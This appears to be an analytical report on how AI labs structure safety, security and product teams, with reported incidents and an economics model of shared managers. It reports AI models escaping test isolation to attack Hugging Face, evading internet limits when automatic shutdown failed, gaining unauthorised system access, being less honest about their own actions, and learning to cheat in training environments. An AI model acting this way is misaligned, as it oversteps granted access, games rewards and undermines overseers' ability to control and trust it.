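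OpenAI's decision to break up its Preparedness team looked badly timed. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put it just days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. But the safety merger was under way before the disclosure, and dividing Preparedness among subject leaders under Jain looks like a continuation of that merger. OpenAI may have planned the change in June and simply gone ahead with it, which would be a strange response to an escaped model but would mean the escape did not prompt the change.

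### Security moves closer to product

OpenAI's safety merger did not affect the staff of Dane Stuckey, who remained chief information security officer. But the product executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August and later took charge of securing the internal systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

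Brockman has described what may be the same episode. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported him as saying that the company paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and had the engineers secure its systems with the help of AI models. A quarter of the projects may not be a quarter of the engineers, but in either account many people stopped building products for a while. OpenAI has since said it is planning another sprint.

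The engineers who could have fixed OpenAI's weak internal security were busy with products until an executive who controlled them moved them to the repairs. This is the clearest case at OpenAI of a manager settling a competition for resources. However, he moved them just weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when officials up to the White House were asking questions, and almost any reporting structure might have led to the same decision. A better test will come when a product deadline and a security repair next compete for the same engineers without that outside pressure.

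Brockman's other duties bear on that test. In November OpenAI broke up its robotics team, moving the research to Chen and the applied and hardware work to the applied organisation that Brockman leads, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Brockman has also been rebuilding the sales leadership. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending after eight months in the job, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Axios cited a source who said he hoped the new leaders would take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses.

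The table shows the lines in November 2026 as far as press reports allow anyone to draw them.

| Work | In charge | Next managers up | How well attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, then Mark Chen | Well: a staff memo, and OpenAI confirmed Jain's role |
| Research | Mark Chen | Probably Sam Altman | Fairly well |
| Security | Dane Stuckey, with Thibault Sottiaux for the internal programme | Probably Greg Brockman | Weakly: employees and unnamed sources |
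| Product | Sottiaux and others | Greg Brockman | Fairly well |

If the table is right, Brockman oversees both security and product, while Chen oversees both safety and model development. Safety shares a manager with security or product only in Altman. Both executives also answer for the side that wants to move fast, since Chen has to produce better models and Brockman has to sell them.

A dispute such as the one over outside researchers involves both pairs. Glaese and Tomek Korbak wanted different things from METR's investigation, although he worked in the safety organisation that she had just taken over. The merger gave Glaese authority over secrecy, but the two evidently still disagreed about it. The security officers who later questioned Korbak about his contacts worked for other managers.

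### Who can stop a launch?

OpenAI has a formal process that can stop a model without the agreement of any of these managers. Most of the process is in the Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks. In the April 2025 version, staff measure each new model in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI. These match the subjects of the three research leaders who report to Jain.

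The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough, and recommends what to do. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development.

The group only advises. Altman, or someone he names, makes the decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for a year at a time, so it is not independent of the people it checks. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left the company in July 2026.

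The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, has more power. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since 2024, and its members' pay and careers do not depend on Chen or Brockman. The committee reviews the safety assessments of major models and can delay a launch. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would have allowed the release.

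Both committees rely on what staff tell them. The people who measure severe risks still work under a head of safety systems, but since July that person has reported to a vice-president who is also responsible for research. Findings may now reach the committees earlier, because the testers see the model sooner, or they may arrive in milder language. An outsider would need to see both the drafts and the final reports to know which.

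The board has at least gained a member who would probably read such a report closely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined recently and has warned that fast progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

### The Hugging Face attack came too early to test the merger

The timing of the Hugging Face attack is a weak basis for judging the merger, though the two came close together. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, and the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

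According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards reduced when they compromised parts of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A test like that takes longer than a weekend to design, approve and build, so whoever chose the safeguards and set up the isolation almost certainly did so under the old reporting lines. The employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had also done so months earlier.

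Chen gave an even earlier origin in September, telling MIT Technology Review that the recent hacks by OpenAI's agents came from one cluster of testing in May and June, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Those months do not match the dates of the Hugging Face attack, so he may have meant the whole series of tests or some of the other incidents. He also has an interest in presenting the problem as old and contained. Whichever of these dates is right, the merger came too late to cause or prevent the attack.

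The attack is slightly better evidence about the spring arrangement. If Chen oversaw safety and Brockman oversaw security by then, responsibility for the test environment was split between them. Researchers had altered many of the internal tools. Judging the models' risk was a job for safety staff, while checking that the environment's barriers worked was a job for security staff, and reportedly nobody did that regularly. A manager over both functions might have noticed the gap, but might equally have approved the test on schedule, as the executives who answered the warning emails did.

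### After the merger: a failed shutdown and a shelved model

Events from August onwards are a fairer test of the merger. Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI now monitors its training runs. This is a real change, because executives had turned down a request for closer monitoring before the attack. The merger was supposed to bring about this kind of cooperation, since safety staff need researchers to allow monitoring of their runs. But OpenAI would have wanted more monitoring under any reporting line after its models broke into another company.

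OpenAI had installed monitoring with alerts and an automatic shutdown within about two months. In September, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, according to Globes. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused the training of its latest models.

Pausing a training run is a decision within research. Under the July chart, Chen or Glaese can order a pause on the advice of safety staff without asking Altman or anyone in product. If the merger has helped at all, it should have helped with these decisions. OpenAI also paused some training in August, so it has done so more than once since the merger. But more than one of these pauses also followed public embarrassment, and nobody outside the company can say how much the merger and the embarrassment each contributed.

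Stopping a launch is harder because the product teams lose something, but OpenAI did this too. In September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and said it had delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the protections. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

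The decision counts against the prediction that safety staff would lose every argument once they reported to research. Someone with the power to stop a release learned of a flaw found in internal tests and stopped the release. The model had apparently harmed no one outside the company, and safety staff often struggle to get others to care about flaws of that kind.

Still, the company had other reasons to wait. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, and it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Another escaped model that autumn could have hurt it more than a late launch, so even a product manager thinking only of revenue might have voted to shelve the model. The decision shows that OpenAI could stop a launch when caution and commercial interest both favored stopping. Since the merger, there has been no publicly known instance of the harder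 case, a worrying test result in a calm year with a rival about to release something better.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at the beginning of October and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had worked there for more than three years, most recently as safety transparency lead in Safety Systems. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew the company's formal safety process well. He spent his last three months in the merged organisation.

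Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and improves the protections. He argued that this approach practically guarantees occasional failures, which grow more serious as the models grow more capable. If one of those failures could be irreversible, the company may not get another chance to improve the protections. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the failed shutdown as examples.

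He compared AI labs with nuclear power stations, whose designers assume staff will make mistakes and add backup systems so that one mistake doesn't become a disaster. He wrote that the labs have "far less redundancy and rigor than this", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wanted the companies to draw on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

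OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and catching problems earlier in training, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported. The events of August and September support that last claim. They also fit Robinson's criticism that OpenAI usually finds out what is wrong by letting it happen, since each of the two pauses followed an incident.

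Robinson's essay has less about reporting lines than its title might suggest. He blamed the confidence and haste of Silicon Valley as a whole, and pointed out that Anthropic had also admitted to switching off some of its protections by mistake. His argument is about doctrine and would apply whether safety reported to research, product or the board. It somewhat supports the view that people keep their idea of the job when their managers change. It does not show that the merger made anything worse, because he did not compare the company before and after July.

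Robinson's position may also have coloured what he saw. He wrote the safety report for each launch, at the end of the process, where any earlier delay left less time for the work. He would have felt deadline pressure more than a researcher who tests models early in training, where the merger was supposed to help first. Yet he and Chen agreed that the pace was fast. Chen wrote in July that release cycles had become much shorter, and Robinson wrote in October that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Chen's answer was to bring safety staff in sooner so that they could keep up. Robinson thought the company should not be moving that fast at all, an objection that merging teams cannot resolve.

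Robinson was one of several people to leave. Agarwal, Achiam and Heidecke had all left in July or early August, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, followed after less than a year in the job. OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers on 1 October. These departures may not reflect safety staff's opinion of the merger. The chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and the number two executive also left that summer, and one source told Axios that colleagues saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. To judge the merger's effect, we would need to compare how often ordinary safety staff and everyone else left before and after July.

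One former safety leader, Madry, announced in October that he was returning to OpenAI. He had left in May to work on making AI more useful to people. He wrote that AI had since entered a different phase of progress and that the safety problems of more capable systems had to become a central priority. According to Infobae, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had asked him to help work out how fast AI is advancing, what follows from it and how this should affect the company's strategy.

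These are some of the questions that Robinson thought the company was neglecting. But the announcements described what Madry would think about and didn't mention any staff he would manage. He will work alongside the chief scientist, while the safety teams report through Glaese to Chen. If Madry concludes that OpenAI is training models too fast and Chen disagrees, they will probably have to take the disagreement to Altman.

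## How do other AI developers arrange these teams?

Google moved responsible-AI staff into its main AI lab in 2024, two years before OpenAI's July merger. Anthropic relies more on an officer who must approve important steps. Meta and Microsoft each broke up a well-known ethics team in 2023. Former xAI employees say its safety team has almost disappeared.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

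Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently as version 3.4 on 8 July. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets it where it is unclear.

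The officer also oversees whether the work gets enough resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such officer when its requests for chips failed. But the policy does not give the officer a budget, and it has no rule for cases where the person who holds the budget refuses to provide resources.

Anthropic's main formal check is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and which plans for development or release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

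The board therefore usually learns of the decision after it is made, but it also sees what the internal critics wrote. That makes it harder for a manager to soften bad news before it reaches the board, which is a common worry when safety teams report to research.

In one case, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the report alone, and the board and the trust must approve it too. This happens when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might conclude that its next model could help a terrorist build a weapon, but would add little to the already high danger because three rivals sell models that are just as helpful. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as additional oversight for special cases. The extra approval is sensible, because anyone who wants to launch can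 argue that rivals are doing it anyway. However, someone first has to judge whether the comparison played a major role, and the chief executive and the officer seem best placed to do so.

The policy would not help much with an ordinary dispute over a launch, because it covers catastrophic risks and the hypothetical coding agent's password leak might not qualify. Even if it did, the next Risk Report could be months away, so the tester would depend on the officer's general duty to approve releases.

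It is also unclear how independent the officer is, because the policy does not state whom the officer reports to or who can dismiss the officer. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Someone that senior can refuse a chief executive more easily than a mid-level risk manager can, and will understand the technical evidence. But a chief science officer also helps build the models, so the arrangement partly resembles OpenAI's decision to put safety under a research executive.

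Anthropic seems to have anticipated part of this problem. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the people who can receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all such complaints, including unfounded ones.

The July version also changed who can read the full Risk Report. Anthropic used to share it with all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest, because some of the information is too sensitive to spread through a growing company. Safety staff would usually want more people to critique the report, while security staff would want fewer people who could leak it. Anthropic has at least put its limit in writing. The researchers OpenAI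 dismissed say that OpenAI had not done so for outside contacts.

### Who chooses Anthropic's board?

A reporting line to the board is only as independent as the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a public share sale, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

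The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither manages a team at Anthropic. A similar committee at OpenAI can halt a release under an agreement with two attorneys general, but the Responsible Scaling Policy gives Anthropic's committee no such power of its own.

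Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, an officer who disagreed with the founders could not count on the trust to win the argument. The founders may be the people at the company who care most about safety, in which case their control would protect the officer from investors, but either way the arrangement depends heavily on the seven founders.

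### How Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security and other work

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

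Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer, so the engineers did not need a permanent new manager. For a few months security took priority over launches, and even over research where necessary, and the criteria kept a team from returning to its product just because a deadline was near. Anthropic did not name the person who gave the security team this authority, but it must have been someone who could overrule the heads of product and research.

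OpenAI made a similar move only after the Hugging Face attack, whereas Anthropic started months before it found any comparable incident of its own. Anthropic gave three reasons: its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers, its staff were using many more AI agents, and it was building new systems faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them. This is some evidence that a lab can give security priority when teams compete for engineers, even without a public scandal, but it is weaker because it all comes from Anthropic.

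The effort also left a serious gap. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company was running the tests, and someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It had mostly relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Moving 150 engineers put more effort into dangers the security team already had in mind, but evidently did not lead anyone to ask about this one.

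Anthropic had a related problem in model training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and receives a score for each. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if a model can raise its score by cheating, it learns to cheat. By the spring, staff were producing new environments faster than the company could check them. For about a month, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it used for its main models. During that time, the teams that monitor quality rebuilt the system, while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults and put each one back only after repairing it.

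Still, some bad environments got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers did this or whom they reported to. Anyone clearing a long queue of warnings, most of which hold up a colleague's work, will be tempted to dismiss some of them. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss and wants the monitoring staff to work more closely with the people who build the environments.

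All this took cooperation between many managers, and Anthropic seems to expect to need more. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which will require departments to coordinate. The Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledges that such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will put pressure on its managers to meet them.

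### Google brings rivals together in one laboratory

For almost a decade Google had two leading AI research groups. It started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The groups worked on many of the same problems and competed for computing power, researchers and credit. DeepMind's leaders also wanted more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure before Google ended the talks.

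In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge as Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind, would run the new laboratory. Jeff Dean, the senior figure at Brain, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai.

The groups had begun to cooperate before they shared a manager. The Information reported in March 2023 that they had put aside their grudges to build a model called Gemini together, because they wanted to catch up with OpenAI. The merger probably made it easier to combine computing power and code, but it is hard to tell how much of the later cooperation it caused. The Gemini project alone might have produced much of it.

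Other friction after the merger came from a conflict between research and commercial secrecy, in which former members of Brain and DeepMind could easily be on the same side. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported complaints from current and former staff that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research that might help competitors. Researchers who had built careers on open publication now worked for a laboratory that also had to help sell products.

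In April 2024 Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into the laboratory, to bring them closer to the people who build the models. Six months later he moved the Gemini app team there too. Hassabis then became the lowest-ranking manager to whom model builders, many safety staff and the makers of one major product all reported. In the hypothetical coding-agent case, a manager in his position could both order the retraining and delay the launch.

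The head of Google DeepMind has limited authority because Google also uses its models in Search and its cloud services, which have their own heads. A dispute between a safety tester at Google DeepMind and a manager in Search could still reach Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

Google DeepMind also has review councils. The company has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer and vice-president for responsibility jointly chaired, and a council on the risks of highly capable AI, which co-founder Shane Legg led. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that crosses certain danger thresholds can go on general release only after a suitable governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. The councils involve people from several teams in the decision, but their chairs are senior members of the laboratory whose models they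 review. Such councils will usually know more about a model than a board committee would, but be less free to refuse its release.

### Meta and Microsoft break up their ethics teams

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the staff would still support this work across the company.

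Meta could reasonably argue that the specialists would now see products earlier. But a specialist who joins a product group usually reports to a product manager, and she loses the colleagues who might have backed her if she objected to a launch.

In the summer of 2025 Meta put its AI research and AI products into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Some of the checks on Meta's releases sit outside that organisation. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks in new features. Meta replied that people would still handle new and complicated cases. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk-review organisation. These reviews mostly concern changes to apps such as Instagram, so the cuts are weak evidence about how Meta tests its most capable models.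 Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to release those models and can ask for more tests or stronger protections.

At Microsoft, a central Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and a separate team called Ethics and Society helped product staff apply them. Microsoft laid off the Ethics and Society team in March 2023 but kept the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer reported that Ethics and Society had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 moved many of the others to product teams.

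Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation. In it, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft said publicly that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the central office.

Both accounts can be true, since a company can employ more people for this work overall and still remove the group that does a particular part of it. Former members said that product staff often did not know how to apply the central office's principles, and that their job had been to show them. For example, a designer may know the rule against unfair treatment and still not know which of three screens to build. Microsoft may have had enough specialists in the product teams by then to answer such questions,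 but it is impossible to tell from the number of employees alone.

### What happened to safety staff at xAI?

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety, so there was no separate head of safety who could disagree with the head of research. His departure, which he announced on 10 February 2026, left both functions without their leader. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) counted him as the sixth of the 12 founders to leave.

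Musk announced a new structure the next day, with four core areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents are supposed to run. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The four areas did not include safety, but that alone does not prove that xAI had no safety staff. They did not include security either, and the company surely has people who protect its computers.

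One former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI", a remark that MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) repeated. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reported another former employee's claim that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged". Both spoke anonymously after a wave of departures, and people who have just left a company are often its harshest critics.

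xAI previously had a safety team. Norman Mu, who had led it, and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, both left in the winter. In a farewell message on X, Mu credited the team with xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards (public descriptions of what a model can do and how the company tested it) and several rounds of safety training.

Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job. He has a point, because engineers who know that a separate department will check their work may check it less carefully themselves, and a small department without power can make a company look safer than it is. But this is difficult in practice because everyone at xAI also has another job. In the example of the coding agent, the engineer who found the flaw would have to weigh it against his own deadline. If he decided to object, he would have to start with the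 manager responsible for the launch.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a California lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit in June. These are allegations, and xAI may have had other grounds for dismissing him. If they are true, Kim relied mainly on his own reporting line to raise the problem, and was dismissed just before he could reach anyone higher up.

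The dismissal came months before Grok users around the world made images that undressed real people. A working safety team might have prevented this, or might have warned about it and been overruled. Kim's suit concerns the period before the February reorganisation, when xAI still had safety staff, so he evidently did not think having a team was enough.

### Comparing the five companies

In the table, "not named" means that the sources in the last column do not identify a manager or decision-maker, though other documents may. Several entries are old, and companies reorganise often.

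| Company | Safety reports to | Security reports to | Product reports to | Who can stop a launch | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not named | Not named | Not named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and the trust must also approve | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, for the teams that moved in 2024 | Not named | Hassabis, for the Gemini app | A governance body, for models past a danger threshold | Google's announcements, 2024; its safety framework, 2025 |
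| Meta | Product and infrastructure groups, after the 2023 split | Not named | Alexandr Wang, for AI products | A leadership team | The Information, November 2023; Meta's announcement and framework, 2025 |
| Microsoft | Partly product teams, partly the Office of Responsible AI | Not named | Not named | Not named | Platformer, March 2023 |
| xAI | No safety unit among the four core areas | Not named | Heads of the four areas not named | Not named | Bloomberg, February 2026 |

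The security column has conspicuous gaps. Companies that have written at length about how they approve a dangerous model rarely say in the same documents who manages the people guarding it. They have some reason for discretion, since intruders can exploit information about security staff, but naming an executive would reveal little.

Anthropic looks much better than xAI in such a comparison and may well be better, but the evidence on Anthropic comes mainly from its own documents, while the evidence on xAI comes mainly from people who left. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of source for both, such as an anonymous survey asking safety staff at each company how often they had objected to a launch and what happened next. Anthropic's policy bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That makes it easier for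 critics to speak, though employees who own shares may still prefer to keep quiet before a public offering.

The companies' teams are also hard to compare because the companies do different things. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as well as its own software, and its 2023 layoffs affected a team that advised on ordinary products. A Responsible Scaling Officer who deals with biological weapons would not have replaced that team. Meta's app reviewers and Google's safety researchers are just as hard to compare, though newspapers call all of them safety staff.

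Outsiders also can't tell which arrangement works best by counting incidents. Anthropic found its three cases of unauthorised access because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review its own tests. If it hadn't looked, its public record that July would have shown fewer incidents, even though the reporting lines and the three intrusions would have been the same.

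## What can a shared manager settle?

Economists have studied a version of this question in ordinary companies. When two units depend on each other, each manager can decide for their own unit, or a shared manager above them can decide for both. Even when the units depend on each other heavily, a shared manager does better only under certain conditions.

### The case for one chain of command

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) quotes the historian Alfred Chandler, who thought that a company with many units and no managers above them was little more than "a federation of autonomous offices". He argued that such offices might save a little by sharing information, but that nobody could coordinate their work.

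A shared manager can weigh one team's goal against another's. Suppose delaying a product launch by two days would let the security team close a serious hole. The head of product has good reason to refuse, and the head of security has little to offer him in return. A manager who answers for both teams loses from the delay and gains from the repair, so she has a reason to compare the two. She can also move engineers or money to the repair herself.

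A shared manager can also end a deadlock. Without one, two managers of equal rank can argue until the launch date, when the lab's default settles the matter, largely regardless of who was right. The product team wins by waiting if the lab launches unless someone stops it, while the safety team does if a launch needs its signature.

Finally, a shared manager can bring checkers in early. A designer might decide in the first week of a project that a coding agent may read saved passwords. If a tester objects then, the team only has to change a diagram, but once engineers have built twenty features that rely on those passwords, the same change takes months of new work. A shared manager can insist that a tester attends early meetings, whereas product managers who invite one from another part of the company can stop inviting her when she becomes inconvenient.

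### Do faster releases make a shared manager more useful?

Shorter release cycles leave less time for testing and settling disputes. Mark Chen cited the "bigger coordination challenges" they bring when he merged OpenAI's safety and research teams, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September, according to Sullivan (2026) in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*. The six days that three managers needed to check the finding in the coding agent example would take up 13 per cent of the longer interval and 23 per cent of the shorter one.

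The same figures support Chen's argument less at his own company, where the interval grew from 46 days to 51. Sullivan also found that the time between completely new flagships had barely changed at either company, because many of the releases were cheaper or faster versions of an existing model. Testers still have to check these versions, but they can probably reuse much of their earlier work.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Tests that were hard enough in spring may therefore be too easy by autumn, and testers who work beside the researchers will notice this sooner.

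Delay may also hurt a product team more than it used to. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026), Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch. If a rival's next model arrives on a fixed date, a lab that launches three weeks late could lose three of its model's busiest weeks. Vercel's customers can switch models very easily, though, so other customers are probably slower to leave.

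But frequent releases can also lower the stakes of a dispute. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later releases. The blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a lab releasing models this often could skip one without losing much. A lab can therefore sometimes fix a problem in the next model instead of arguing for weeks about the current one, especially if no rival is about to overtake it.

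### Two teams and one testing schedule

Alonso and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company with two units. Each unit has to make one choice, d. Each also has a local ideal, θ (theta), the choice that would suit it best if it could ignore the other unit, and only its own manager knows what that is. Unit i then loses

(dᵢ − θᵢ)² + δ(dᵢ − dⱼ)²

The first term is the loss from departing from the unit's own ideal. The second is the loss from a mismatch with the other unit, j, and δ (delta) sets how much a mismatch matters. Because the formula squares each gap, a four-week gap causes four times the loss of a two-week gap.

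In an AI lab, the product team might choose how many weeks its launch schedule leaves for testing, while the safety team chooses how many weeks of tests to prepare. If the two plans differ, either the product launches before the tests are finished or engineers wait around for results, which hurts both teams. Suppose the product team's ideal is 0 weeks, the safety team's is 8 and δ is 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such losses in a lab.

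A shared manager who knows both teams' ideals and wants the smallest total loss sets product's plan at 3.2 weeks and safety's at 4.8, for a total loss of 25.6. Setting both plans at 4 weeks would remove the mismatch but raise the loss to 32, because each team would be further from its ideal.

If the two managers know each other's ideals but decide separately, and each cares only about his own unit, then with δ at 1 each settles halfway between his own ideal and the other's choice. Product allows 2.67 weeks and safety prepares 5.33 weeks of tests. The total loss is 28.4, only about 11 per cent higher than under the shared manager.

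Separate managers do worse if one can commit first. A product manager might announce a launch date that leaves 1.6 weeks for testing, knowing that safety will have to adjust. The safety manager's best reply is to prepare 4.8 weeks of tests, and the total loss rises to 33.3, most of which falls on safety. Alonso and colleagues found that when one unit decides before the other, a shared manager always does better than separate managers once a mismatch matters enough. This is a strong argument for a shared manager in AI labs, where product managers often announce dates to customers and the press.

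### What do the teams tell her?

The shared manager got the best result only because she knew both ideals. If she hears that safety needs 2 weeks, perhaps because someone toned down a bad finding on its way to her, she chooses 0.8 and 1.2 weeks. The true loss is then 47.2, far more than under separate managers.

The safety manager has a reason to misstate his needs in the other direction. If he honestly asks for 8 weeks, he gets only 4.8, because the shared manager also has to consider product. He would most like her to believe that he needs 12. She would then choose 4.8 weeks for product and 7.2 for safety, which would halve his team's loss but raise the total to 35.2. He may be sincere about the danger and still exaggerate because he expects her to compromise.

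In the economists' model, the shared manager knows that people do this and discounts what they tell her, but she still loses detail. She can believe a safety manager who says he needs a lot of testing, but she can't tell whether he means seven weeks or nine. The further a unit's ideal is from the average, the less precise a report she can trust from it.

This explains the paper's most surprising result, that separate control can work better even when coordination matters greatly. As a mismatch becomes more harmful, a shared manager pushes harder for a compromise and pays less attention to what each unit says it needs, so both unit managers exaggerate more. Under separate control, the same change makes the managers more truthful with each other, because each needs to know what the other will do to avoid a mismatch that would hurt them both.

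It does better, though, only if the managers care enough about each other's units. The table gives expected losses from the paper's formulas for managers who know only their own ideals. The second column shows the share of a manager's concern that goes to his own unit, so 50 per cent would mean equal weight to both units. Losses are scaled so that 100 is the loss if the company fixed both choices in advance and ignored everything the managers learned afterwards.

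| Cost of mismatch (δ) | Concern for own unit | Loss with a shared manager | Loss with separate managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 100% | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 53.9 | 56.7 |
| 1 | 60% | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 60% | 49.6 | 49.5 |

Separate managers do better than a shared one when a mismatch matters little, even if they care only about their own units. They also do better however much a mismatch matters, provided that no more than about 61 per cent of their concern goes to their own unit. But in the last two rows their advantage is almost zero, so the result is a better argument against assuming that coordination requires a shared manager than for abolishing one.

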